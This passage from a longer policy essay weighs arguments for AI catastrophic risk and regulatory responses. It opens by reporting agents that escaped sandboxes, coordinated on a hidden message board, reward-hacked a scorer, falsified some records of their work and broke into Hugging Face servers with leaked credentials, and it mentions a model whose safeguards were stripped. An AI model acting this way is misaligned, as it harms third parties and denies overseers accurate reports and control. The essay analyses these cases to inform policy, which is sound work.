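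The most important incident began at OpenAI. In May 2026 the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and gave many of them no access to the internet or to each other. Agents found ways around both restrictions. They left notes for one another on an internal service, which became an unofficial message board. In early July their activity crashed the service. OpenAI's security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. The team then resumed a difficult set of hacking tests.

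By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. Agents began to look for answers on other companies' systems. One agent found login credentials that users had left exposed online for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

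Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the full results, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises them for Redwood. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators read the reasoning that agents had written down while working, and found that agents most often joined because they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

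Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It disclosed in July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. These cases are weaker evidence of disobedience than OpenAI's. If a company tells an agent to attack a practice target but mistakenly leaves real ones reachable, the agent may harm strangers while more or less following instructions.

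### Whether goals diverge

The case for divergence is much older than these incidents. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, AI Frontiers, 2025) sets it out and then criticises it. The case rests on two ideas. *Orthogonality* is the claim that intelligence and good goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that certain behaviours, including gathering resources, deceiving opponents and avoiding shutdown, are useful for almost any goal. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a powerful AI has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It makes them but can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it eventually turns the solar system into counting equipment.

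Salib and Goldstein reply that language models tend to pick up roughly human goals along with human reasoning, because developers first train them to imitate human text, and that the models don't seem to maximise anything. The older argument doesn't fit this kind of training, because it treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals. They also cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found gaps in the reasoning from instrumental convergence to catastrophe and concluded that it contains only "grains of truth".

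Reasoning models get a second stage of training that rewards them for reaching correct answers by any line of thought that works. Salib and Goldstein warned in May 2025 that this training could pull models away from human-like goals. They also think that even human-like AI systems could come into conflict with people over resources, as people do with each other.

OpenAI's account of July 2026 supports their warning about the second stage of training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack and found increasing rates of complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of its tools. The training had then reinforced this behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking because the system finds an unintended way to earn a high score. OpenAI said in its technical report that the incident was as much a failure of alignment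 as of security.

The July agents also resembled the paperclip counter more than Salib and Goldstein would have expected. Most of them had already got the right answer to their task by cheating. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would reject an answer without evidence of a proper solution, so they kept attacking other systems for days. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for such evidence, and the continued attacks didn't improve their scores. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, although the agents' ultimate goal was only to pass a test.

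One case can prove only so much about AI systems in general. A single unreleased model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The investigators called the main model "highly persistent", and OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards on tasks that may have had no solution. An ordinary model doing ordinary work might never act this way. But companies will want persistent agents, because an agent that gives up easily is little use on a week-long project.

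Goals can also diverge to different degrees. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a spectrum of goal-directedness, from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. The July agents were somewhere in the middle, since they pursued one narrow aim with great ingenuity and then interfered with each other's work. A strange goal also doesn't always lead to harm. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AI motives to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. Some systems already have divergent goals, but the incidents give much less support to the stronger claim that powerful systems will have goals incompatible with human survival.

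### Whether systems act against instructions

Records published by OpenAI make it hard to accept that none of the agents in the July attack understood they were doing anything wrong. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, and then weighed this against its goal of solving the task. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused, but a different agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Fortune (2026) had given a milder interpretation on 29 July, four weeks before the records came out. It reported that the agents may not even have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

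So at least some agents could state the limit but treated it as one consideration among several. The premise requires this behavior, and the UK Institute's simulated attacks on targets outside the assignment are further evidence of it. The premise does not require malice. OpenAI says that the models had no malicious intent, which is reassuring about their motives, but a model that deleted someone's hospital records could harm that person whatever its intent.

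Deception of the developers would be more worrying, because it would defeat the monitoring people rely on. The evidence for it is mixed. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained deliberately falsified records of what an agent had done. But a reader could easily tell that all of these came from tests, and Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people; they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. An agent that learns to fool a scorer well has learned most of what it would need to fool a person, but nobody has shown that it would also be motivated to do so.

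### Whether AI systems have enough power

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks the argument fails here. In a paper summarised in Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, he calls AGI an unscientific myth that distracts from real policy problems. He identifies three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have desires of their own, and that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited physical power. An AI system runs in a data centre, where people supply its electricity, replace its chips and repair its cooling. It would need something like an army of robots to manage without them. Physics also limits how large a machine can be and how much it can compute.

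These points are strong against an all-powerful machine, but mass harm doesn't require one. The July agents had no robots, but they still gained control of servers at a company unrelated to their tasks. An agent that did the same to a power grid would cause physical harm through machines people had already built. A system with money or stolen accounts could also pay people to do what it can't do itself, and they wouldn't have to know who was paying.

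Mueller's argument works better against extinction. A system that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply and so destroy itself, unless robots could run the power stations and chip factories. A system with any concern for its own goals would therefore have a reason to wait for such robots. That reason disappears if people build them, and it would not restrain a system too short-sighted to consider it. Still, for the next few years, AI's dependence on people makes a catastrophe with survivors much more plausible than extinction.

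The 2026 incidents barely test this premise. They show that agents can break into real companies and that hundreds of them can divide up the work. Nobody died, and according to OpenAI the attack affected none of its customers' data. The agents were also badly organised. One posted on the message board that another group was blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause. Killing a million people, or overthrowing a government as Christiano fears a swarm could, would take far more capability and coordination than anyone has observed.

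### Whether people correct them in time

Mueller's second objection is that people can reprogram a machine that misbehaves. His example is a boat-racing video game in which an AI learned to score more by circling than by finishing the race. He treats this as a fault in the reward system that programmers can fix. OpenAI uses the same game to introduce its account of July, but as an early example of a problem that has grown more complex as models have become more capable. Both are right about the boat, but it differs from the later cases because anyone watching it could see at once that something was wrong.

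OpenAI took much longer to recognize what was happening. The first note on the message board dates from 12 May. A team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July crash didn't understand what this meant. Their repairs kept the agents off the internet for only a few days. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

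However, OpenAI regained control once it understood what was happening. It stopped the tests, locked away the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and delayed its largest training runs. The incident is strong evidence that people can be slow to notice a problem, but weak evidence that they would be unable to act. A real loss of control would require agents that could keep operating after people tried to shut them down, for instance by copying themselves to computers the developer can't reach.

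Outsiders know less about this premise than about the others, partly because of how OpenAI arranged the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the early signs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also left out how well the company's safeguards and planned fixes work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for wider investigations of such incidents, to establish whether an agent would have done worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's fixes address the cause.

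OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators writes that it might be the last one people get. That could be true if later agents are better at hiding, or if the next failure is much larger. But there could also be more warnings if companies keep running new agents with imperfect safeguards and keep having small accidents.

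### What expert opinion adds

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, so people often turn to surveys. The most detailed recent one is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its three rounds ran between September and November 2025, before any of the incidents above. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

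Experts in the study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies continue as they are. They put the three risks closest to misuse and loss of control well above 10%. Their estimates fell by almost half when they assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
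|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

This study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. A bad enough computer worm could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. An expert who put the chance of catastrophic cyberattacks at 20% may have been thinking mostly about financial losses, and the published averages don't separate those from deaths.

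The risks also can't be combined as if they were independent, because a single event could count under several headings. If 18 independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. In the extreme case where every smaller risk came true only when the largest did, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined figure, and warn readers not to infer that the experts thought it was high.

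The choice of experts probably pushed the numbers up, because people who study a danger for a living and volunteer to answer questions about it are likely to be more worried than average. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks, and a self-nomination form. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. Participants rated only the risks on which they considered themselves expert, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

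Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. But those tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, so different definitions explain part of the gap.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey is less open to the charge that it polled only the worried, because most of the researchers who answered it do not specialise in risk. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But people who know how to build AI systems do not necessarily know how societies fail, and the respondents' two answers about automation were 69 years apart.

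Surveys like these show that more than a few eccentrics take catastrophe seriously, but they can't establish whether the chance is 1% or 10%, because nobody can check the experts' past predictions of such events against results. Agreement among the experts is also weaker evidence if they have all read the same arguments. The Delphi experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record. The surveys give lawmakers estimates of the chance of mass harm that range from well under 1% to over 20%, depending on who is asked and what counts as a catastrophe.

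## Whether law should plan for a catastrophe that is not proved

Nobody can prove that AI will cause a catastrophe, but some legal scholars think law should act on the possibility. The strength of their case depends on what they want law to do. Research into whether a court could order a data centre to shut down restricts nobody, so even a remote danger can justify the effort. Requiring companies to get a licence before they train a model could cost billions and delay useful products, so it needs a stronger argument.

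### The case for taking extreme scenarios seriously

In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. According to *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), they agreed that AI will have large effects across society, though they disagreed about how large and how soon. They also agreed that those effects could include large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom", for example through bioterrorism, cyberattacks or mass surveillance, and that lawyers have a distinctive part to play in reducing the danger.

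The group thinks lawyers can help mainly because misalignment resembles the principal-agent problem, which lawyers already know. In that problem, an agent acts for a principal but has different interests, and the principal can't watch everything the agent does. Company law deals with this when managers run a firm for its shareholders. Lawyers also have experience writing rules for systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict.

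Agreement at a meeting hosted by a safety organisation is weak evidence that the danger is real, since people who doubt it are less likely to attend. But the propositions are modest. They include no probability or date, and the group followed them with more than 60 research questions instead of a bill. One is whether an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would be a "taking", for which the US Constitution requires the government to compensate the owner. Another is whether rival developers would break competition law by agreeing to pause. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can still want these questions answered in advance, because a government in an emergency would have no time to litigate them.

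The complaint that law neglects rare disasters is older than the current AI industry. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal judge well known for applying economics to law, counted AI among the possible catastrophes, along with asteroid strikes, particle-accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism. In his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he wrote that law was "making little contribution to the control of catastrophic risks". He thought lawyers might even be raising the risk by exaggerating how much vigorous measures against terrorism would restrict civil liberties. The terrorism example also shows a danger in his approach, since a government can use fear of a disaster to justify powers it wanted anyway.

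Part of the neglect comes from procedure. In the United States, a White House office reviews the costs and benefits of major regulations, but *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) points out that the office almost always reacts to rules that agencies have proposed. It has little influence over which problems the agencies choose to address. If no agency proposes a rule to prevent a particular disaster, nobody in this process calculates whether such a rule would be worthwhile.

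Kolt gives further reasons to plan ahead in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that lawmakers, like people in general, overlook such events, and that ordinary risk analysis encourages them to dismiss whatever is improbable or hard to quantify. AI companies won't guard against these events themselves, because they are racing each other and would not bear most of the harm from a disaster. He adds that prevention is often cheaper than repair, that it keeps other policies available for later, and that no sum a court could award would make up for some losses. In his example of such a loss, attackers exploit a flaw in the AI systems that control aviation, kill at least as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and set off a war.

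In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) want government to regulate AI as a technology, from design and training onwards, although they don't think a large AI calamity is likely and think an existential one is less likely still. They suggest that companies might need a licence before they develop a new system. Rules for particular uses, such as credit decisions, would come too late for some dangers. The article opens with an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost roughly $5 million to train. The model then answered questions about recreating the 1918 influenza virus that it had previously refused to answer. Once anyone can download a model, a law on how it may be used will not stop people who ignore the law.

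To argue that an unlikely disaster justifies requiring a licence, Arbel, Tokson and Lin need a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. They use two, expected loss and maximin, which can give different answers.

### Expected loss

The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would kill 10 million people. Economists value deaths in money by asking what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At $10 million per life, the loss from the disaster would be $100 trillion.

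The rule is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly probability of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points, which is the $10 billion cost divided by the $100 trillion loss. Lowering that probability from 1% to 0.98% would be worth twice the cost.

| Change to the example | Break-even cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each life valued at $5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Rule costs $100 billion a year | 1 in 1,000 |
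| Disaster kills 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Disaster kills 800 million | 1 in 800,000 |

The value of a life, which critics of this method often attack, makes little difference here. Halving it only doubles the required cut in risk, whereas people disagree about the size and probability of the disaster by factors of hundreds. The probability used must also be for a disaster of the size assumed. In the Delphi survey of AI experts in late 2025, the highest average estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophe over five years, or about 4.7% a year. If the experts were thinking of 10 million deaths, the rule would need to remove only about 1/470 of that risk to justify its cost. But the survey also counted a financial loss of just over $100 billion as a catastrophe. For a loss of that size, the rule would have to cut the yearly chance by about ten percentage points, more than double the whole risk.

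A low probability doesn't settle the question either. The lowest estimate from the forecasting tournaments was a 0.01% chance by 2030 of a disaster that kills at least 800 million people. Spread over eight years, that is about 1 in 80,000 a year, and the rule would be worth its cost if it removed a tenth of that risk.

It is uncertain whether the rule would remove a tenth of the risk, or any of it. The Delphi experts lowered their estimates by almost half when they assumed practical precautions, but those precautions covered efforts by governments and companies in general, and a single statute would achieve less. It could also raise the risk if it drove development to less careful companies. Supporters of regulation tend to put far more effort into showing that the danger is real than into estimating how much of it their rule would remove, although the calculation depends equally on both.

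*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) describes how a regulator can decide without exact numbers. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. In the example above, the regulator could adopt the rule if it were known to cut the yearly risk by between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50. If the range ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 50, the break-even point would fall inside it, and the regulator could not use this method to decide. Posner had a similar difficulty. According to the Center for Effective Government, he remained committed to cost-benefit analysis in principle but recognised that it was hard to apply when probabilities were unknowable and benefits incalculable.

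### Maximin

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without considering probabilities. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either receive $100 or are shot. With option B, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you should choose B. If you knew that A would almost certainly bring the $100, you might reasonably take it, but Gardiner supposes that you know nothing about the chances.

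Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them. Sunstein suggests that AI may be an example. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has grounds for an answer.

Even defenders of maximin restrict it to special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls thought it most suitable when three conditions hold together: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, he cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes he could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. AI arguably meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. It fails the one about gains if the safe option is a ban, because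 AI could greatly improve health and wealth. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive in some conditions. He later gave an example in which maximin would require banning a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin nevertheless think maximin is well suited to AI. They reply that regulation need not be a ban, and that many of AI's benefits come with harms, as when economic growth puts people out of work. They also argue that avoiding extinction can justify giving up even enormous gains, because human life is already very valuable and people will keep inventing things without superhuman help. Later generations can speed up development if they judge it safe. This is a decent argument for delay when the danger is extinction. It is weaker for smaller disasters,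 from which survivors would recover, and speeding up later would not help patients who had already died waiting for a delayed drug.

A more basic problem is that strict maximin would reject the $10 billion rule in the example. The rule makes the disaster less likely but doesn't exclude it, so the worst outcome is 10 million deaths and a $10 billion bill with the rule, and 10 million deaths without it. Since maximin ignores how likely the outcomes are, it favors having no rule. It would reject a licensing system for the same reason unless the system made the disaster impossible, and Arbel, Tokson and Lin don't claim that it would.

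They need a weaker principle, and Kolt has one. He wants cost-benefit analysis to give more weight to the worst outcomes, though he doesn't say how much more, and he rejects any precautionary principle that puts safety above everything. If a regulator counted each death in a catastrophe twice, the break-even cut in the example would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Weighting the worst outcomes keeps maximin's advantage of taking disasters seriously, but it requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without.

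### Who carries the burden of proof

In June 2026 the legal scholar Paul Ohm reviewed the work of Narayanan and Kapoor for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He thinks calling AI a normal technology matters most because it puts the burden of proof on people who claim that the coming years will be unlike anything in the history of technology. He concedes that they may be right, but writes, "I am not betting on it". People have "seen a lot and survived a lot", so he considers it more reasonable to expect normality.

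Ohm is right that people should require more evidence to believe an unusual claim than an ordinary one. But courts and regulators also have to decide how to act on claims they don't fully believe, and the burden of proof for those decisions depends on which mistake would be worse. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, even though most people who took it untested might well survive. A regulator who thinks a catastrophe improbable could still reasonably ask a developer for evidence of safety, if that evidence is not too expensive to produce.

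Regulation also does not depend on AI being exceptional. Arbel, Tokson and Lin compare AI to nuclear reactors and research on deadly viruses, which are useful, dangerous and closely regulated. Safety codes also govern normal technologies such as electricity.

Humanity's survival of past inventions is reassuring about moderately large disasters, because people would have noticed if inventions regularly killed millions. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, since nobody would be left to report one. Sunstein makes a related point by citing the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that when people know very little, methods such as treating the present as a guide to the future are "liable to collapse." Sunstein's example is the inference that AI will be harmless because past inventions were. Ohm also wrote a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack gave the other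 side some of the evidence he asked for about how AI systems behave, but hardly any about mass death.

### Whether fear of AGI distracts from present harms

Milton Mueller argues that AGI distracts from real policy problems, and the full title of his *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls it an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that companies' constant promises of imminent AGI tilt debates about what AI is already doing to society. Legislatures have limited time, and time devoted to superintelligence leaves less for problems such as biased hiring software. Companies may prefer that legislators focus on superintelligence. Arbel, Tokson and Lin themselves accuse Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of acknowledging catastrophic risks in 2023 while lobbying against many forms of meaningful regulation in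 the short term.

They still call the conflict a "false choice". In their view, legislators can amend a law against present harms when new dangers appear, and lawsuits over small failures can expose a faulty system before it causes greater harm. Fear of catastrophe can also bring in support from politicians who would never have voted for a bill about privacy or discrimination. They compare this to climate change, where people who accept the long-term danger also tend to recognise the immediate harms.

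The analogy shows that one person can hold both concerns, but the two may still compete for funding. How much they compete depends on the measure. Compulsory incident reports, legal protection for whistleblowers and an agency with competent engineers would help with both kinds of harm, but screening synthetic DNA orders would not help a job applicant whom an algorithm had wrongly rejected. The range of AI laws that US states passed in 2025 suggests that legislators can handle more than one AI problem in a year, though agencies may not be able to enforce all of those laws.

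Distortion is a more serious charge than distraction, because a law based on a false picture of AI could do harm even if legislators had plenty of time. For example, a statute that assumed a single all-powerful machine might not cover a large group of ordinary agents. But Mueller's argument doesn't count against laws aimed at hacking or engineered pathogens, since neither danger requires AGI.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

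The expected-loss rule is flawed because an advocate can win any argument by enlarging the stakes, whatever the facts about AI. If the disaster in the example killed everyone alive, about 8 billion people, the $10 billion rule would pay for itself by cutting the yearly probability by 1 in 8 million. If the calculation also included a trillion people who would otherwise be born, a cut of about 1 in a billion would be enough. No evidence could ever show that the yearly probability is below 1 in a billion.

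His opponent can likewise imagine a plague that only a superhuman AI could stop, give it a one-in-a-million chance, count the same trillion people, and conclude that any delay to AI is unforgivable. When both sides can produce such numbers at will, the calculation doesn't help anyone choose.

Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic is one way to stop this. Sunstein notices an awkward consequence, which is that anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic must know something about its probability. The requirement also needs a threshold, and any exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary. A lawyer might do better to ask for a mechanism, with some evidence for each step, as a court does when it asks how the defendant's act led to the injury. That standard would exclude a machine that destroys humanity by a method nobody can describe, but a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's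 help can meet it at least in part.

Regulators can also check whether the case for a proposal depends on the largest numbers. They can leave out extinction and future generations, assume a disaster that kills 10 million, and see whether the rule's benefits still exceed its costs. In the example, they do if the rule cuts the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000, which is a small but not absurdly small reduction. Arbel, Tokson and Lin go further and describe extinction as a harm far greater than the sum of all the deaths, because it would also end the human story and make much past sacrifice pointless. Many readers will agree, but if a loss has no upper limit, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh every other consideration. Their argument is easier to defend when it relies on their other claim, that the risk is "non-trivial".

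### Precautions that create risks

Sunstein's main worry about precaution is that removing one danger can create others or remove benefits just as large. An extreme policy against climate change would raise energy prices and push people into poverty. Strict rules on genetically modified crops could deny cheap food to people who badly need it. Writers once used those crops and nuclear power as model cases for maximin, but Sunstein observes that both examples now look badly out of date. Kolt mentions pandemic lockdowns that reduced access to healthcare, and warns that heavy restrictions on AI could slow work on making it safer.

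An expected-loss calculation can include such effects. If the rule in the example also delayed medical advances that would have saved 1,000 lives a year, its cost would double to $20 billion, and the break-even cut in risk would rise to 1 in 5,000. With 10,000 lives a year, the total cost would be $110 billion, and the rule would have to cut the risk by more than 1 in 1,000. Maximin is much less useful here, because banning advanced AI might leave humanity defenceless against a pandemic, while allowing it might cause one. The worst outcomes could therefore be equally bad, and maximin would give no basis for choosing between the two policies.

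Arbel, Tokson and Lin answer that government can relax regulation in an emergency, such as an approaching asteroid that only a powerful AI could deflect. They anticipate the objection that it might then be too late, and say that this can't justify having no regulation at all. That is fair, but the possible lack of time does favour rules that let research continue, because a government can't use systems that nobody has built.

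Their better point is that a mistaken delay is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. But laws can be hard to reverse too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that law must not chase technology, however fast technology changes, partly because of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. If a licensing requirement kept out competitors, a leading AI company would lobby to preserve it long after the danger had passed. A duty to report incidents would give the company much less reason to lobby, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

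## Whether to regulate now, wait, or build capacity first

A government that wants to reduce the danger from AI also has to decide when to act. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know which changes to make. By the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

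AI policy already has an example of acting too early. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering only models that cost over $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but California would still have needed a new bill to change the threshold. Acting too late can be worse, because no law can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

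### Waiting, and building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think laws aimed at superintelligence would address the wrong danger. Such laws usually try to limit how many people have powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on releasing models for download. Their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, calls this approach nonproliferation. They worry more about people who use AI for their own ends, such as terrorists, or companies that exploit workers, and they think nonproliferation makes those dangers worse. If everyone depends on a few models, one flaw exposes everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Malicious developers would ignore the licences, and falling training costs would make them harder to catch.

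They also object in principle to restricting people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But astronomers had seven years to take those measurements, so the comparison supports waiting only if AI researchers also have enough time.

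They prefer a policy of resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for example, work whether an attacker learned his methods from a chatbot or a library. They list several "no regret" measures that would help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They would also cautiously encourage open models and competition, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they defend resilience against a critic who thinks AI's emergent capabilities justify restrictions on what companies can release.

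They are confident partly because they expect organisations to make a system prove itself in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misreads its instructions would fail early. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this argument because OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they took access that nobody had given them, and customers' caution can't prevent harm at that stage. The AI Futures Project disputes other parts of the case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it.

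### Leaving safety to the market

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards but makes no special rules for AI. Companies have some reason to be careful, since a disaster would ruin their reputation and bring regulation. Libertarians can also point to nuclear power. Winter and Bullock accept that barriers to it have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. A milder version of the view, in Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), is that AI is risky but lawmakers should consider where the risk arises and whether a proposed law targets that point. To prevent an engineered pandemic, for instance, a legislature might do better to regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA than companies that train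 models.

Winter and Bullock reply that almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes about as important to armies as those weapons, governments will have to oversee it somehow, so they think the libertarian position implicitly assumes that AI won't become that powerful. This argument is a little unfair, since a person could expect very powerful AI and trust governments with it even less than companies. Their better objection is practical. Companies could jointly write an excellent safety standard, but they could not force a rival to follow it when billions of dollars were at stake.

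### Restricting development until it is safe

In its strict form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might endanger the public until whoever wants to do it proves it is safe. For AI, this could mean a ban or a licensing system like the one for new drugs. The European Union uses a milder version that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. Some proposals would delay AI development until a set date. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described in Shaastra's *Pause You Leap*, would have governments and companies delay superintelligence until 2040 to allow time for safety work.

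Of the four policies, only precaution is meant to prevent the first catastrophe by stopping the technology that could cause it. Winter and Bullock object that research would continue in authoritarian countries. They also think governments are terrible at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. In the interview *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) also discussed the problem that European governments may make rules they lack the expertise to enforce. This is especially serious for licensing, because an official who can't judge a developer's evidence of safety has to approve every application on trust or refuse them all.

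Winter and Bullock add that a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That claim was easier to defend in April 2026 than it is now. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, employees of AI companies have since published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's own proposal is to avoid heavy rules for now while quickly building the government's ability to make good ones later. They make four assumptions:

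1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody can be confident about what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
3. Such a powerful technology, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

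An earlier draft also assumed that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. The published essay drops this assumption, so a pessimist can accept the argument too. Libertarians can still reject the third assumption. The argument depends most on the fourth, because without it a government could wait and see.

The measures they recommend mostly collect information or build expertise:

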